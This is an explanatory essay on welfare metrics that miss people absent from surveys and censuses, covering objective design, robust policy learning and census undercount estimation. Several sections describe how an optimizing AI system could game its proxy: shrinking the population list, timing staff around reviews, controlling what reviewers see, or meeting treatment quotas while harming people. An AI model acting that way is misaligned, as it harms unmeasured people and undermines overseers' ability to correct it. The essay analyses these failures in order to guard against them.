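Statistical error is another reason for restraint in breaking results down by group. In a survey of 5,000 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, the overall mean has a standard error of 0.03 points. For a group that makes up 2% of the sample, the standard error is 0.2 points, as large as the effect of policy A. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An analyst who uses the conventional 5% threshold to test 20 independent groups that a policy did not affect has a 64% chance of finding an apparent change in at least one.

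A breakdown by group describes only the members of each group who are in the data. Suppose again that the 50 measured people at 2.6 and the 100 missing people all live in one poor district. Under policy B, the figures for that district go blank, which should prompt somebody to ask why. Under policy A, the district's measured mean rises from 2.6 to 2.8 while its true mean falls from 2.87 to 1.6, so the breakdown would falsely reassure anyone worried that the policy had left the poor behind.

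In 2015 the World Bank set up a commission of economists, chaired by Atkinson, to review how it measures global poverty. The commission's third recommendation was to investigate "the extent to which people are 'missing' from the global poverty count" and to propose national adjustments where appropriate. It also asked for a review of the population figures behind the estimates.

In its reply, *Monitoring Global Poverty* (2016), the World Bank accepted the recommendation in principle and said that progress would need more money and help from other organizations. However, it discussed only the review of population figures and did not mention adjusting for people whom surveys miss. The Bank called another proposal, to publish error margins that cover every source of error and not just sampling, one of the commission's most important, but said it lacked the staff to do this. It declined to let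 an outside body audit its estimates, saying an audit would be incompatible with its researchers' independence.

The Bank has since become more open about coverage. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *March 2026 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform* (2026) notes that the Bank's database now flags surveys that don't cover a whole country, for example because of conflict. These flags warn users but don't change the poverty rates.

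UN population estimates include refugees and others who have fled their homes, but the surveys behind national poverty rates often don't. Multiplying such a rate by the full population in effect assumes that displaced people are as likely to be poor as everyone else. The World Bank–UNHCR Joint Data Center's *Data on the Forcibly Displaced* argues for including them in national statistics and gives examples of countries that have begun to do so.

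### Reported satisfaction and objective conditions

The commission also suggested asking people whether they considered themselves poor. The Bank declined, saying that a single standard method for more than 130 countries would not capture how differently people understand poverty. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object more fundamentally to relying on what people report, because the deprived often adjust their hopes to what seems possible, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences.

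Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows in that society were generally much worse off. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in an Andhra Pradesh village who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. If the programme made them less satisfied, a satisfaction metric would record it as a harm.

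Sen and Nussbaum propose judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as living to old age or taking part in politics. This approach would count women's lack of water as a deprivation regardless of what the women said about it. But someone has to choose which capabilities to include, and an expert's list can reflect people's own priorities as poorly as GDP does.

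Supporters of asking people directly argue that people know things about their lives that no register records, and that their overall judgement supplies the weights that composite indices lack. This approach leads to the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. A programme that raises 100 people by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values each at about £13,000, which makes the programme worth about £1.3 million. A WELLBY has the same value for a rich person as for a poor one, whereas in an analysis based on what each would pay, the value of a benefit can depend on income.

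Adaptation is also incomplete. In surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years, the psychologist Richard Lucas found in 2007 that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and recovered little afterward. This is evidence that reported satisfaction can reflect lasting harm, but it comes from people who had known something better, and Sen's argument is strongest for people who never have.

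WELLBYs can also change how exit looks, because they are summed rather than averaged. The 900 measured people produce 5,400 WELLBYs a year. Under policy B, the remaining 850 produce 5,270, so the total falls while the mean rises. But the total rises too if an analyst multiplies the mean of those who answered by the whole population, which gives 6,000 before the policy and 6,200 after it. Summing also doesn't protect against diversion, since policy A raises the measured total to 5,580. For deaths, the result depends on which score researchers treat as no better than being dead, because the death of somebody below that score would count as an improvement.

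Objective indicators can also cover people who never answer a survey. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP uses both objective and subjective indicators, and regards the gap between them as informative. If reported satisfaction and deaths both rose in a district, the government would have reason to check whether some people had stopped answering the survey and whether others had lowered their expectations.

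### When being counted is dangerous

Being included in the data can harm people as well as help them, though the argument so far rests on the assumption that it leaves them better off. Census counts bring money and political representation, and officials can more easily ignore a problem that nobody has measured. But the same records can help a government find people it wants to detain or deport.

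In 1942, the US Census Bureau gave the army detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, which helped officials plan their removal to internment camps. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records that year. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later showed that in 1943 the Bureau also handed over the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. In the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered.

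Registering people for aid can create the same danger. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected personal data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that the Bangladeshi government had passed details of at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, the country they had fled. Refugees had to register to get the card they needed for food and other help. The agency said it had asked for their consent to share the data, but many of the refugees interviewed said nobody had told them it would go to Myanmar.

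Refusing to be counted can be a reasonable choice. An undocumented mother may judge that a small, uncertain increase in her neighbourhood's funding isn't worth any risk of deportation. But her refusal also deprives her neighbours of some representation and makes their district's figures less accurate.

Anonymity solves only part of the problem. The army's counts in 1942 contained no names, but they still showed where Japanese Americans lived. Breaking data down by migratory status, religion and small area, as advocates of disaggregation recommend, makes this sort of targeting easier. But measuring a group's welfare doesn't require identifying its members, so a small anonymous sample can be enough where a permanent register would be dangerous. Even a sample may be too risky if people fear the government that runs it.

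### Indicators as targets

The choice of indicator may matter less than what people do with it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control, an idea now known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about the money supply, which stopped having a reliable relationship with the rest of the economy once governments used it to guide policy. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in 1976, about social programmes, that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a campaign against crime under President Nixon, in which police forces improved their figures by not recording crimes or by classifying them as less serious.

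Policy A fits Goodhart's version, because it breaks the link between the welfare of measured people and that of their missing neighbours. Policy B is closer to Campbell's, because it damages the indicator itself, much as schools did when they kept weak pupils out of a test. A better formula does not help with either problem, and some critics conclude that welfare indicators should inform decisions but never become targets.

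Advocates of measurement reply that goals without indicators get neglected. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP writes that "what we measure shapes what we value", and people it consulted warned that an overcomplicated alternative could leave GDP as the default. Facebook's experience gives the reply some support, since the company was already optimizing for engagement before it tried to promote meaningful interactions.

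The welfare of people missing from the data is itself an unmeasured goal, so this reply also supports trying to measure it before setting a target for everyone else's. Where that isn't possible, a compromise comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that when workers divide their effort between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure, strong rewards for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the rest. An employer may then do better with weak rewards or none. A hospital manager whose pay hardly depends on waiting-list figures has little to gain from taking patients who still need treatment off the list, but also has less reason to treat them sooner.

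## Writing an objective that takes account of missing people

Weak incentives can limit the damage from a flawed metric, but a system that optimizes still needs an objective. One way to compare candidate objectives is to test them on the two policies from the example of 1,000 people. Policy A diverts clinic staff from the shelter, and policy B makes 50 badly-off people drop out of the survey. An objective accepts any policy that raises its score. A good objective would reject both A and B, but accept a third policy, C, which raises wellbeing by 0.2 points for everybody, including the 100 people missing from the data.

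No objective that uses only measured scores can pass this test. Under policies A and C, the same 900 people give the same answers, so any formula that depends only on those answers gives both policies the same score. Using that score to choose policies means either approving the diversion or rejecting the real gain. Policy B is easier to detect because it changes how many people answer.

### Scoring missing people at zero

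The most cautious objective is the sum of the measured scores divided by the size of the target population instead of by the number of people who answered. This gives every missing person a zero, so it equals the lowest possible true mean. Policy B (exit) lowers it from 5.40 to 5.27 and policy A (diversion) raises it to 5.58, so maximizing this objective would rule out exit but still allow diversion.

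An objective that scores missing people as zero permits diversion because they contribute the same constant under every policy, whether their lives improve or collapse. Giving them a 3 instead of a zero would add 0.3 to the score both before and after policy A, so the policy would still change the score by the same amount. Assuming the worst about missing people makes a report more cautious, but it gives a system no incentive to treat them better.

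The protection against exit is also weakest for the people who need it most. Each person who leaves lowers the objective by their own score, so losing the worst-off lowers it least, and losing someone who scores zero doesn't lower it at all. If making the 50 leave freed enough money to raise everyone else's score by 0.16 points, a system optimizing this objective would adopt policy B. A designer could score missing people below the bottom of the scale, so that losing anyone lowers the objective, but the system would then gain more by pressing people to answer.

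The designer also has to know the size of the target population and keep the system from changing it. If the system could delete the 50 leavers from the official population list, the objective would divide by 950 instead of 1,000 and rise from 5.40 to 5.55. A system could also raise its score by 0.3 without helping anybody, by interviewing the 100 missing people. This would make the data more complete, but a system with a small interviewing budget would raise its score most by looking for the well-off among them first.

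### Minimax regret and no-harm rules

A designer can apply worst-case reasoning to the change a policy makes instead of to the level of welfare. The minimax regret rule does this by picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative. Economists including Manski and Jörg Stoye have studied the rule for decisions in which the data don't identify a policy's effect.

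Without assumptions about the missing people, policy A could change the true mean by anywhere from −0.82 to +1.18. Adopting it could lower the mean by 0.82, while rejecting it could forgo a gain of 1.18, so the minimax-regret choice is to adopt it. If the designer can adopt the policy in some places and not others, adopting it in 59% of places (1.18 / 2.00) minimizes the maximum regret, at 0.48.

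This range is centred on +0.18, which is what the measured people's gain adds to the true mean. Because the missing could gain or lose 10 points each, the two possibilities cancel out and the choice depends only on the measured gain. If the designer instead knows that policy A can only hurt the missing, by at most L points each, adopting it could lower the true mean by 0.1L − 0.18, and rejecting it could forgo a gain of 0.18. Under minimax regret, the designer rejects the policy only if L is above 3.6, twice the break-even loss, so a designer who correctly believed that nobody could lose more than 2 points would still adopt it.

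Minimax regret also accepts policy B. The true mean could change by anywhere from −1.13 to +1.37, a range that extends further upward because the 50 people who left at 2.6 have more room to rise than to fall.

The same reasoning can help describe a population. When a large sample has gaps, the midpoint of the worst-case range is the estimate with the smallest maximum error. Manski and Tabord-Meehan (2017), in *Evaluating the maximum MSE of mean estimators with missing data*, compared estimators by their largest possible mean squared error (the average squared error over repeated samples). For ten people, yes-or-no outcomes and up to half the answers missing, this maximum was 0.073 for the midpoint and 0.114 for the estimator that does best when nothing is missing. If the data were missing at random (MAR), the midpoint did worse, at 0.068 compared with 0.027.

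However, the midpoint is a poor target because it scores every missing person at 5. Policy B raises it from 5.90 to 6.02 by replacing 50 scores of 2.6 with 5s, while policy A raises it to 6.08.

A stricter, no-harm rule accepts a change only if its lowest possible effect, compared with the status quo, is not negative. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, prove a version of this for deciding whom to treat. If the possible effect on a type of person ranges from harm to benefit, the rule that maximizes the worst-case improvement keeps the baseline policy for that type.

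| Objective or rule | Policy A (diversion) | Policy B (exit) | Policy C (a real gain for all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Missing people scored at zero | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Minimax regret, no assumptions | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| No-harm rule, no assumptions | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The no-harm rule rejects policies A and B, but it also rejects C and nearly everything else. With 10% of people missing, it blocks any policy that raises measured scores by less than 1.11 points. A designer can relax the rule by assuming a limit on how much each missing person could lose. If that limit is 1.7 points, the lowest possible effect of policy A is +0.01, and the rule accepts both A and C.

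A system can satisfy a no-harm rule by doing nothing, and the rule protects whichever arrangement came first. Suppose policy A is already in place and somebody proposes sending the staff back to the shelter. The measured people would certainly lose 0.2 points each, and nobody has data on what the residents would gain, so the rule blocks the proposal.

Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, warns of a similar bias in methods that minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far its score falls below the best it could get under any option. Suppose there are only two options: the status quo, which gives a rich group 9 and a poor group 2, and a compromise, which gives them 6 and 4. The largest regret is the poor group's 2 under the status quo and the rich group's 3 under the compromise, so the method keeps the status quo. Cousins suggests combining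 all groups' regrets in a way that gives less weight to the group with the largest regret.

### Learning a policy from people with recorded outcomes

Economists have also developed ways to learn from data which people a programme should serve. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed the best-known one, empirical welfare maximization, in 2018. The designer chooses a set of permitted rules, such as "offer training to people below some level of education and earnings". The method then estimates the average outcome under each rule and picks the highest:

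estimated welfare of a rule = (1/n) × the sum of outcome / chance of the treatment received

The sum covers only the people whose actual treatment matches what the rule would have given them. In the experiment Kitagawa and Tetenov used, the US National Job Training Partnership Act Study, researchers randomly chose two-thirds of applicants to be eligible for training. Among the people in the sum, each eligible person therefore counts 1.5 times and each ineligible person counts 3 times, to stand in for similar people who received the other treatment.

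The chosen rule's expected shortfall from the best permitted rule is at most a constant times √(complexity / n), where complexity measures how flexible the permitted rules are and n is the sample size. Quadrupling the sample halves this limit. But the guarantee assumes that the people in the study have the same distribution of outcomes as the people the rule will serve. If the study leaves out people in the shelter, more data bring the chosen rule closer to the best rule for everyone else.

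A group can also be at risk when it has some data but not much. Cousins shows that a system choosing among many options is more likely to overfit to groups with small samples, so a model can look fair on its training data but be biased against those groups in practice. Suppose a system tests 20 policies that have no effect, each on a separate sample of 25 people from a small group whose wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking policy will appear to raise the group's wellbeing by about 0.75 points on average. With 2,500 people in each sample, the false gain would be about 0.07. Cousins' remedy is to keep collecting data on each group until the estimates are precise enough, but someone has to identify the group first.

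Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, replace the overall average with the average among the worst-off fraction α:

welfare at α = (1/α) × the integral from 0 to α of the outcome at each percentile

If α is 1, this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the lowest outcome. The application to the job-training study covered 9,223 applicants, using earnings over 30 months as the outcome and simple rules based on education and earlier earnings. The rule that was best for the mean gave the bottom quarter average earnings of $453, 14.6% less than the $531 they would have had under the rule designed for them. The rule for the bottom quarter lowered the overall mean by only 5.4%.

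The trade looks less attractive in dollars, because it gains $78 for each person in the bottom quarter but loses $900 per person averaged over everyone. The gain is also uncertain, since both estimates for the bottom quarter have standard errors above $40. A designer might still prefer the trade, depending on how much more an extra dollar matters to someone earning almost nothing.

Welfare at α is the lowest mean of any group that contains at least a share α of the people studied. The method therefore fails on policies A and B in the same way as the robust metric described earlier. The mean of the worst-off tenth of those measured rises from 4.2 to 4.4 under policy A and to 6.2 under policy B.

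Combining the method with a score of zero for missing people fixes the problem with policy B. The mean of the worst-off fifth of all 1,000 people starts at 2.2. Policy B lowers it to 1.55, but policy A still raises it to 2.3. The combination also fails if α is no larger than the missing share, because the worst-off fraction is then made up entirely of missing people scored at zero, and no policy that leaves them missing can change its mean.

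Jin and colleagues deal with hidden confounding, where something unrecorded affects both who gets a treatment and how well they do. In the job-training study, about 23% of people did not follow their assignment, and those who chose to train may have been more motivated. The designer sets a limit, Λ, on how strong such hidden influences could be:

1/Λ ≤ true odds of treatment / odds predicted from recorded characteristics ≤ Λ

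If somebody's recorded characteristics imply a 50% chance of training and Λ is 2, the true chance lies between a third and two-thirds. The method then maximizes one of two worst cases over all the possibilities that fit the data and this limit:

worst-case welfare = lowest possible mean outcome under the rule

worst-case improvement = lowest possible difference between the rule and the baseline

Maximizing worst-case welfare and maximizing worst-case improvement can lead to different decisions. Suppose a type of worker would earn between $14,000 and $20,000 with training and between $12,000 and $17,000 without it. To maximize worst-case welfare, we compare $14,000 with $12,000 and offer training. To maximize worst-case improvement over no training, we compare $14,000 with $17,000 and don't offer it.

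When Λ is 1, meaning no hidden influences, both versions train nearly everyone in the study. At 1.5 or above, the improvement version trains almost nobody. At 2, the welfare version trains only people with at least 10.5 years of education and earlier earnings below $35,144, and from 2.5 it trains only about 5%. The researchers' calibration suggests a Λ of 2.5 for the improvement version and 4.5 for the welfare version, at which both exclude nearly everybody. The greater caution also didn't favour the most disadvantaged, since the welfare version's minimum education for training rose from 7.5 years at a Λ of 1 to 10.5 years at 2.

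The method had the opposite effect in data on 3,826 children and Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor families. The best rule assigned no children to Head Start when hidden influences were ignored, but it assigned a disadvantaged group to the programme when Λ was set to 3.6.

Neither method accounts for people with no data. Hidden confounding leaves researchers unsure how a person would have done under the other treatment, but they still have one observed outcome for everyone in the sample. They have no outcome for somebody in the shelter, and Λ doesn't limit what that person's outcome could be.

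### Following everyone who was there at the start

A designer cannot tell policy A from policy C by measured scores alone, and so needs other facts. One of the easiest to collect is a list of who was in the data at the start. The objective can then average over everyone on that list, whether or not they still answer.

If the objective keeps the 50 people who left under policy B at their last known score of 2.6, the mean of the original 900 stays at 6.0. If it scores them at zero, the mean falls to 5.86. Either version stops a policy from scoring higher because people left, including in services whose dissatisfied users quit.

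This approach has the same drawbacks as any long-running study. Researchers have to trace people who move, and the list gradually stops resembling the population because it excludes newcomers. People who were missing at the start stay missing, so policy A is still acceptable under the objective.

Keeping the last known score also lets a system hide harm. Suppose it is about to cut a service that the 50 people at 2.6 rely on, which will lower their scores to 1.0. If they keep answering, the mean falls by 0.09. If they have already left, the mean doesn't change, so the system scores higher by driving them out before the cut. Scoring leavers at zero prevents this, but then the system can raise its score by paying people to answer the survey instead of improving their lives. A system that controls the starting date could also enrol people during a temporary bad spell, so that their recovery counts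 as its own improvement.

### Floors and limits on side effects

A designer may have no wellbeing scores for the shelter's residents but still know that the shelter exists and how many hours clinic staff spend there. The objective can then forbid any policy that reduces those hours. This floor on staff hours rules out policy A, which works by moving staff out of the shelter, and allows policy C if it leaves the staff in place. Giving missing people a score of zero rules out policy B, so the two rules together give the right answer on all three policies.

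The floor on the shelter's staff hours works because those hours provide information about how the policy affects people missing from the data. But a floor protects only the resources the designer thought to include and the groups the designer knows about. For example, a policy that harmed the shelter by closing the nearest bus stop would still satisfy the floor on staff hours.

Floors also block some good changes. If moving a few hours of staff time would barely affect the residents and would help 900 other people, the rule would still forbid it. A floor can also provide less for each person as the shelter grows. Thirty staff hours a week provide 18 minutes for each of 100 residents, but only 12 minutes for each of 150.

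An optimizer can meet a floor on staff hours without helping anyone, by sending staff when the residents are out or without medicines to give. It also gains nothing by exceeding the floor, so the floor in effect determines how much the group gets. Requiring completed treatments instead of staff hours would prevent these empty visits, though the system could then choose the residents who are quickest to treat.

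A more general approach is to limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system must hold constant everything its proxy leaves out, and the proxy otherwise matches the true goal, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This constraint would rule out policy A because it lowers the wellbeing of people missing from the data.

Taken literally, the restriction would also rule out policy C, because C raises their wellbeing. In the example of four people, it would keep the two well-off missing people at 6.78 each and leave the two measured people at 2 each with no resources, although moving some resources to them would raise the true total from 17.6 to 20. A designer could forbid only harmful side effects, but would then need evidence of harm to people who have no scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a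 large and unknown set of things. In practice the designer would monitor a list of indicators for the shelter, and the system could stay within every limit while doing harm that the indicators don't measure.

### Counting treatments without verifying the reasoning

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who can't check how an AI system reaches its decisions but can count how many people it treats in each group. The designer sets the share of each group that the system must treat, and the system chooses the individuals. Each treated person counts as 1 if the treatment helps them and −1 if it doesn't, and each untreated person counts as 0. The designer doesn't know whether the system shares the designer's goal or has the opposite one.

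Suppose treatment would help four people in a group of nine, and the designer requires the system to treat exactly four. An aligned system treats the four who benefit, for an average value of 4/9 per person, while a misaligned system treats four of the other five, for an average of −4/9. An auditor who counts treatments would find four in both cases.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the system can use any information about individuals, changing the required share never improves this trade-off. Every unit of possible benefit brings an equal unit of possible harm. They therefore caution against relying only on limits on treatment rates.

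Restricting the system's information does improve the trade-off. Suppose the designer gives it only data that cannot single out the people whom treatment would fail, so that at least a third of the people with any given profile would benefit. The designer also lowers the required share to a sixth. In the best case, everyone treated benefits, which is worth 1/6. In the worst case, only a third of them do:

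1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18

The possible benefit is smaller than before, but it is now three times the possible harm. This restriction suits groups in which treatment usually fails. In groups where treatment usually works, the designer should instead limit how well the data can identify people who would benefit.

They also show which groups to hand over to the system. In their example, treatment helps 4/9 of people under 40, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. As designers become more cautious, they should stop using the system first for the oldest group, then for the middle one, and last for the youngest, whose success rate is closest to one half.

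If the shelter had to provide a set number of treatments, policy A would be revealed as soon as appointments fell. The hostile system in the model is an extreme case, since a system that maximizes measured wellbeing has no reason to harm residents on purpose. Its objective just doesn't depend on which of them it treats. If it filled the quota of four in nine at random, the expected result would be a loss of about 0.05 per person, so a treatment quota can cause a small net harm even when the system isn't hostile.

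The method also requires the size of each group and the share of its members whom treatment would help. A designer may know neither for people missing from censuses and surveys. Estimating that share from last year's clinic patients could repeat the original problem, because people who never reached the clinic may respond differently to treatment.

### Revising the objective as needs appear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a human sees the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. Review alone can't rule out a loss, because the system might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain before the next review. Only switching the system off at once would do that, and it would also rule out any benefit.

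The result improves if we assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces something outside the proxy only when this frees resources for something inside it. The human then builds the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, which is called their sensitivity. If the system changes the world slowly enough between reviews, every step raises true utility.

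In the four-person example, a person with score s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the rule puts the two worst-off people in the proxy. The system starts with two people at 2 and two at 6.78, and raises the first two until everyone is at 5. If it overshoots, leaving the first two at 6 and the other two at 3.74, the next review puts the other two in the proxy instead.

Combining revision with the limit on side effects gives the strongest result. At each review, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, while the system holds the rest constant. In the example, the system first moves one person at 2 and one at 6.78 to 5, then does the same for the other pair, reaching the best possible total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to an optimum, but the proof needs the assumptions behind both remedies.

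Revision takes reviewers' time and slows the system down. A system can also exploit the schedule, for example by staffing the shelter's clinic in the week of each review and moving the staff elsewhere afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not hinder people's ability to change its proxy. Controlling what reviewers see would be one way of hindering it.

The larger difficulty is that the human in the model sees everything, including what the proxy omits. After policy A, a reviewer who has only the survey results sees 900 people doing slightly better and has no reason to change the objective. Revising the objective helps the residents only if somebody visits the shelter, or if clinic records, deaths or complaints show that their lives have got worse.

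## Checking a welfare metric for people it has missed

A census agency has to estimate how many people it failed to find, and it can't do this from the completed forms alone. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), a study of Uruguay's 2023 census, points out that an agency knows about homes where nobody answered, but needs outside sources to detect homes and people it never identified. The agency can recount a sample of places, or use birth, death and migration records to calculate how many people there should be. An auditor can use both methods to check who is missing from a welfare metric.

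### Counting twice

Suppose a census finds 900 residents of a town and a separate survey finds 800, of whom 720 were also in the census. The survey has found 80% of the people in the census. If being in the census makes no difference to a person's chance of being in the survey, the survey has also found 80% of everyone in the town, so the town has 1,000 residents. In general,

population = first count × second count / number found in both

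Statisticians call this dual-system estimation. According to *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025), it began as a way to estimate the size of wildlife populations. The second count doesn't have to be complete. In the example, 980 people are in at least one count, and the formula adds 20 who are in neither.

The US Census Bureau repeats the count only in a sample of areas. As the National Academies explain, the bureau compiles a new address list for this survey and keeps the two operations separate, so that a home missing from one list may still be on the other. It then matches people between the two, allows for duplicates and other false records, and applies the resulting correction to similar people in the rest of the country. The matching has to be accurate, because if clerks miss 36 of the 720 matches in the example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,053.

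### People whom both counts miss

The formula is inaccurate when the same people are hard to find in both counts. Suppose that, in a population of 1,000, each count has a 95% chance of finding each of 900 people and a 30% chance of finding each of the other 100. The table shows the expected results.

| | True number | Each count finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 900 | 855 | 812 | 900 |
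| Hard to find | 100 | 30 | 9 | 100 |
| Everyone, treated as one group | 1,000 | 885 | 821 | 954 |

The single estimate is 46 people too low. The second count finds 93% of the people in the first, but only 55% of those the first missed, so the overlap makes both counts look more complete than they are. About 51 people are in neither count, and the formula adds only 5 to account for them.

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer only if the auditor knows who belongs to which group. A rough label may help very little. Suppose the auditor can only separate renters from homeowners, and the renters include all 100 hard-to-find people and 200 others. The two estimates then add up to 955, barely better than 954.

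Chance also strongly affects estimates for small groups. With only 9 expected matches among the hard-to-find, 6 matches would give an estimate of 150 and 12 would give 75. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* describes models that make such estimates more stable by using information from other groups.

A third count can reveal the problem without any labels. In the example, it would find 94% of the people who were in both earlier counts but only 74% of those who were in just one. These shares would be equal if everyone were equally easy to find. But no number of counts can detect people who have no chance of being in any of them. If no count could reach the 100, the estimate would be exactly 900.

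*A probability model for census adjustment* (Freedman, Stark and Wachter, 2001) uses the term correlation bias for the error that arises when people counted in the census are more likely to respond to the later survey than people the census missed. This error makes the population estimate too low. *The Fifth Cell* (Wachter and Freedman, 2000) estimates that 3 million people were missing from both the 1990 US census and the figures that would have corrected it.

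The Census Bureau tried to remove this bias when it evaluated the 2000 census. It assumed that the survey's estimate of women was correct, then raised the estimate of men until the ratio of men to women matched the one implied by birth and death records. If those records imply 90 men for every 100 women, and the survey estimates are 1,000 women and 850 men, the correction adds 50 men. The Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003) gives the net error with and without this step, where a minus sign means an undercount.

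| Group | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | +1.12% | +0.49% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | +0.53% | −1.84% |
| Hispanic | −0.42% | −0.71% |

The correction turned an apparent overcount of Black residents into an undercount. The Bureau had no suitable records for Hispanic residents, so it used the ratio for everyone who was not Black. It acknowledged that this might be wrong, since people without immigration papers may avoid both the census and the survey, and women may do so as much as men. Assuming that correlation bias was as large for Hispanic residents as for Black residents raised the estimated Hispanic undercount to 3.17%.

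### Births, deaths and migration

Demographic analysis estimates a population without trying to find anybody at home:

expected population = births − deaths + net immigration

The Bureau adds up these figures over several decades and compares the total with the census. For people aged 75 and over, it uses enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, because older birth records have gaps. Someone who avoids both the census and the follow-up survey still has a birth certificate, so demographic analysis can detect people dual-system estimation misses.

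*Harrison Testimony* (Harrison, 2021) lists the undercounts this method found between 1940 and 2000. The total undercount fell from 5.4% to 0.1%, but the gap between Black residents and the whole population narrowed only from 3.0 percentage points to 2.7. Anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

The method works less well for immigrants. Estimates of immigration come partly from the American Community Survey, which depends on reaching people at home. For 2020, the Census Bureau's low and high estimates of the migration component differed by 2.4 million people. Its estimates of the overall census error ranged from an overcount of 0.22% to an undercount of 1.21%.

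Here too, the results depend on how people are assigned to groups. The National Academies report that the census may have done anything from slightly overcounting Hispanic children under five to undercounting them by 14%. The range is wide mainly because the low population estimate includes a baby as Hispanic only if the mother is, while the high one includes babies with either parent Hispanic. Demographic analysis also gives mostly national results, because movements between states are hard to estimate. It can't separate omissions from duplicates either.

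An auditor can use the same check for a smaller population, such as the pupils of a school or the clients of a benefit office. Last year's number, plus arrivals, minus deaths and recorded departures, should equal this year's. This check would have flagged the El Paso high school whose second-year class was less than half the size of its first-year class a year earlier.

### Whether to correct the census

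Once the Census Bureau could estimate whom it had missed, it had to decide whether to add those people to the official count. *1990 Census* (1991), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, puts that census's net undercount at 5.3 million people based on the follow-up survey and 4.7 million based on demographic analysis. The Bureau's director had decided in 1987 to adjust the count, but the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, overruled him. After a lawsuit, the department agreed to reconsider, but Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher decided against an adjustment in July 1991.

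The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996) sets out Mosbacher's reasons for not adjusting the census. He accepted that adjustment might bring the national total closer to the truth. But the census exists to divide House seats, so he cared more about each area's share of the population, and he wasn't confident that adjustment would improve the shares.

Adjusting a census for people it missed can make the total population more accurate but each city's share of it less accurate. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 residents, and a census counts 98,000 in one and 95,000 in the other. An adjustment based on a small survey changes these figures to 104,000 and 98,000. The error in the total falls from 7,000 to 2,000, but the first city's share, which should be 50%, rises from 50.8% to 51.5%.

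Mosbacher also feared "political tampering". Small changes in the method could move seats between states, and officials could work out which states would gain before choosing one. He thought local leaders might also put less effort into the count if they expected statisticians to correct it. Deseret News' *Mosbacher defends census decision* reported that Charles Hayes, a Black congressman from Illinois, told him that the failure to count many Black residents did them "a great disservice". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal as a reasonable choice where experts disagreed. It did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed an adjustment.

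Freedman, Wachter and colleagues (1994), in *Adjusting the U.S. Census of 1990*, argued that correcting the census for a small undercount could easily add more error than it removed, and that the Census Bureau's case for adjusting rested on "quite unreasonable assumptions". The method also applied the same correction to everyone in a group, wherever they lived. One of the more than 1,000 groups was Asian and Pacific Islander men aged 65 or over who rented homes in the central cities of five western states, including Alaska and Hawaii. Correlation bias is a weaker argument for leaving the count alone, because it implies that the adjusted total would still have been too low.

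Other experts disagreed. Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences how to make the census more accurate, and all three of the Academy's panels recommended using a survey to correct the 2000 count. The Bureau planned to do this and to visit only a random sample of the households that didn't return their forms. In an area where 800 of 1,000 homes had replied, it would visit 100 of the other 200 and use the results to estimate the remaining 100.

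In *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked both plans for dividing House seats. The justices held, five to four, that the Census Act prohibits sampling for that purpose, so they did not decide the constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *Census 2000* notes that the ruling did not forbid using adjusted figures for other purposes, such as drawing districts within a state.

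The Bureau still intended to produce adjusted figures for those purposes, but later revisions to its survey results supported the sceptics. In March 2001, the survey showed a net undercount of 1.18%, and an adjustment would have added more than 3 million people. By 2003, the Bureau had revised this to a net overcount of 0.49%, which meant that the census total was already about 1.3 million too high. It decided not to adjust its annual population estimates even with the revised figures, because it thought they might improve accuracy on average but could not be confident about individual places. Leaving the estimates unadjusted kept a known bias, since the revised survey showed that the census had overcounted non-Hispanic White residents by 1.13% and undercounted non-Hispanic Black residents by 1.84%.

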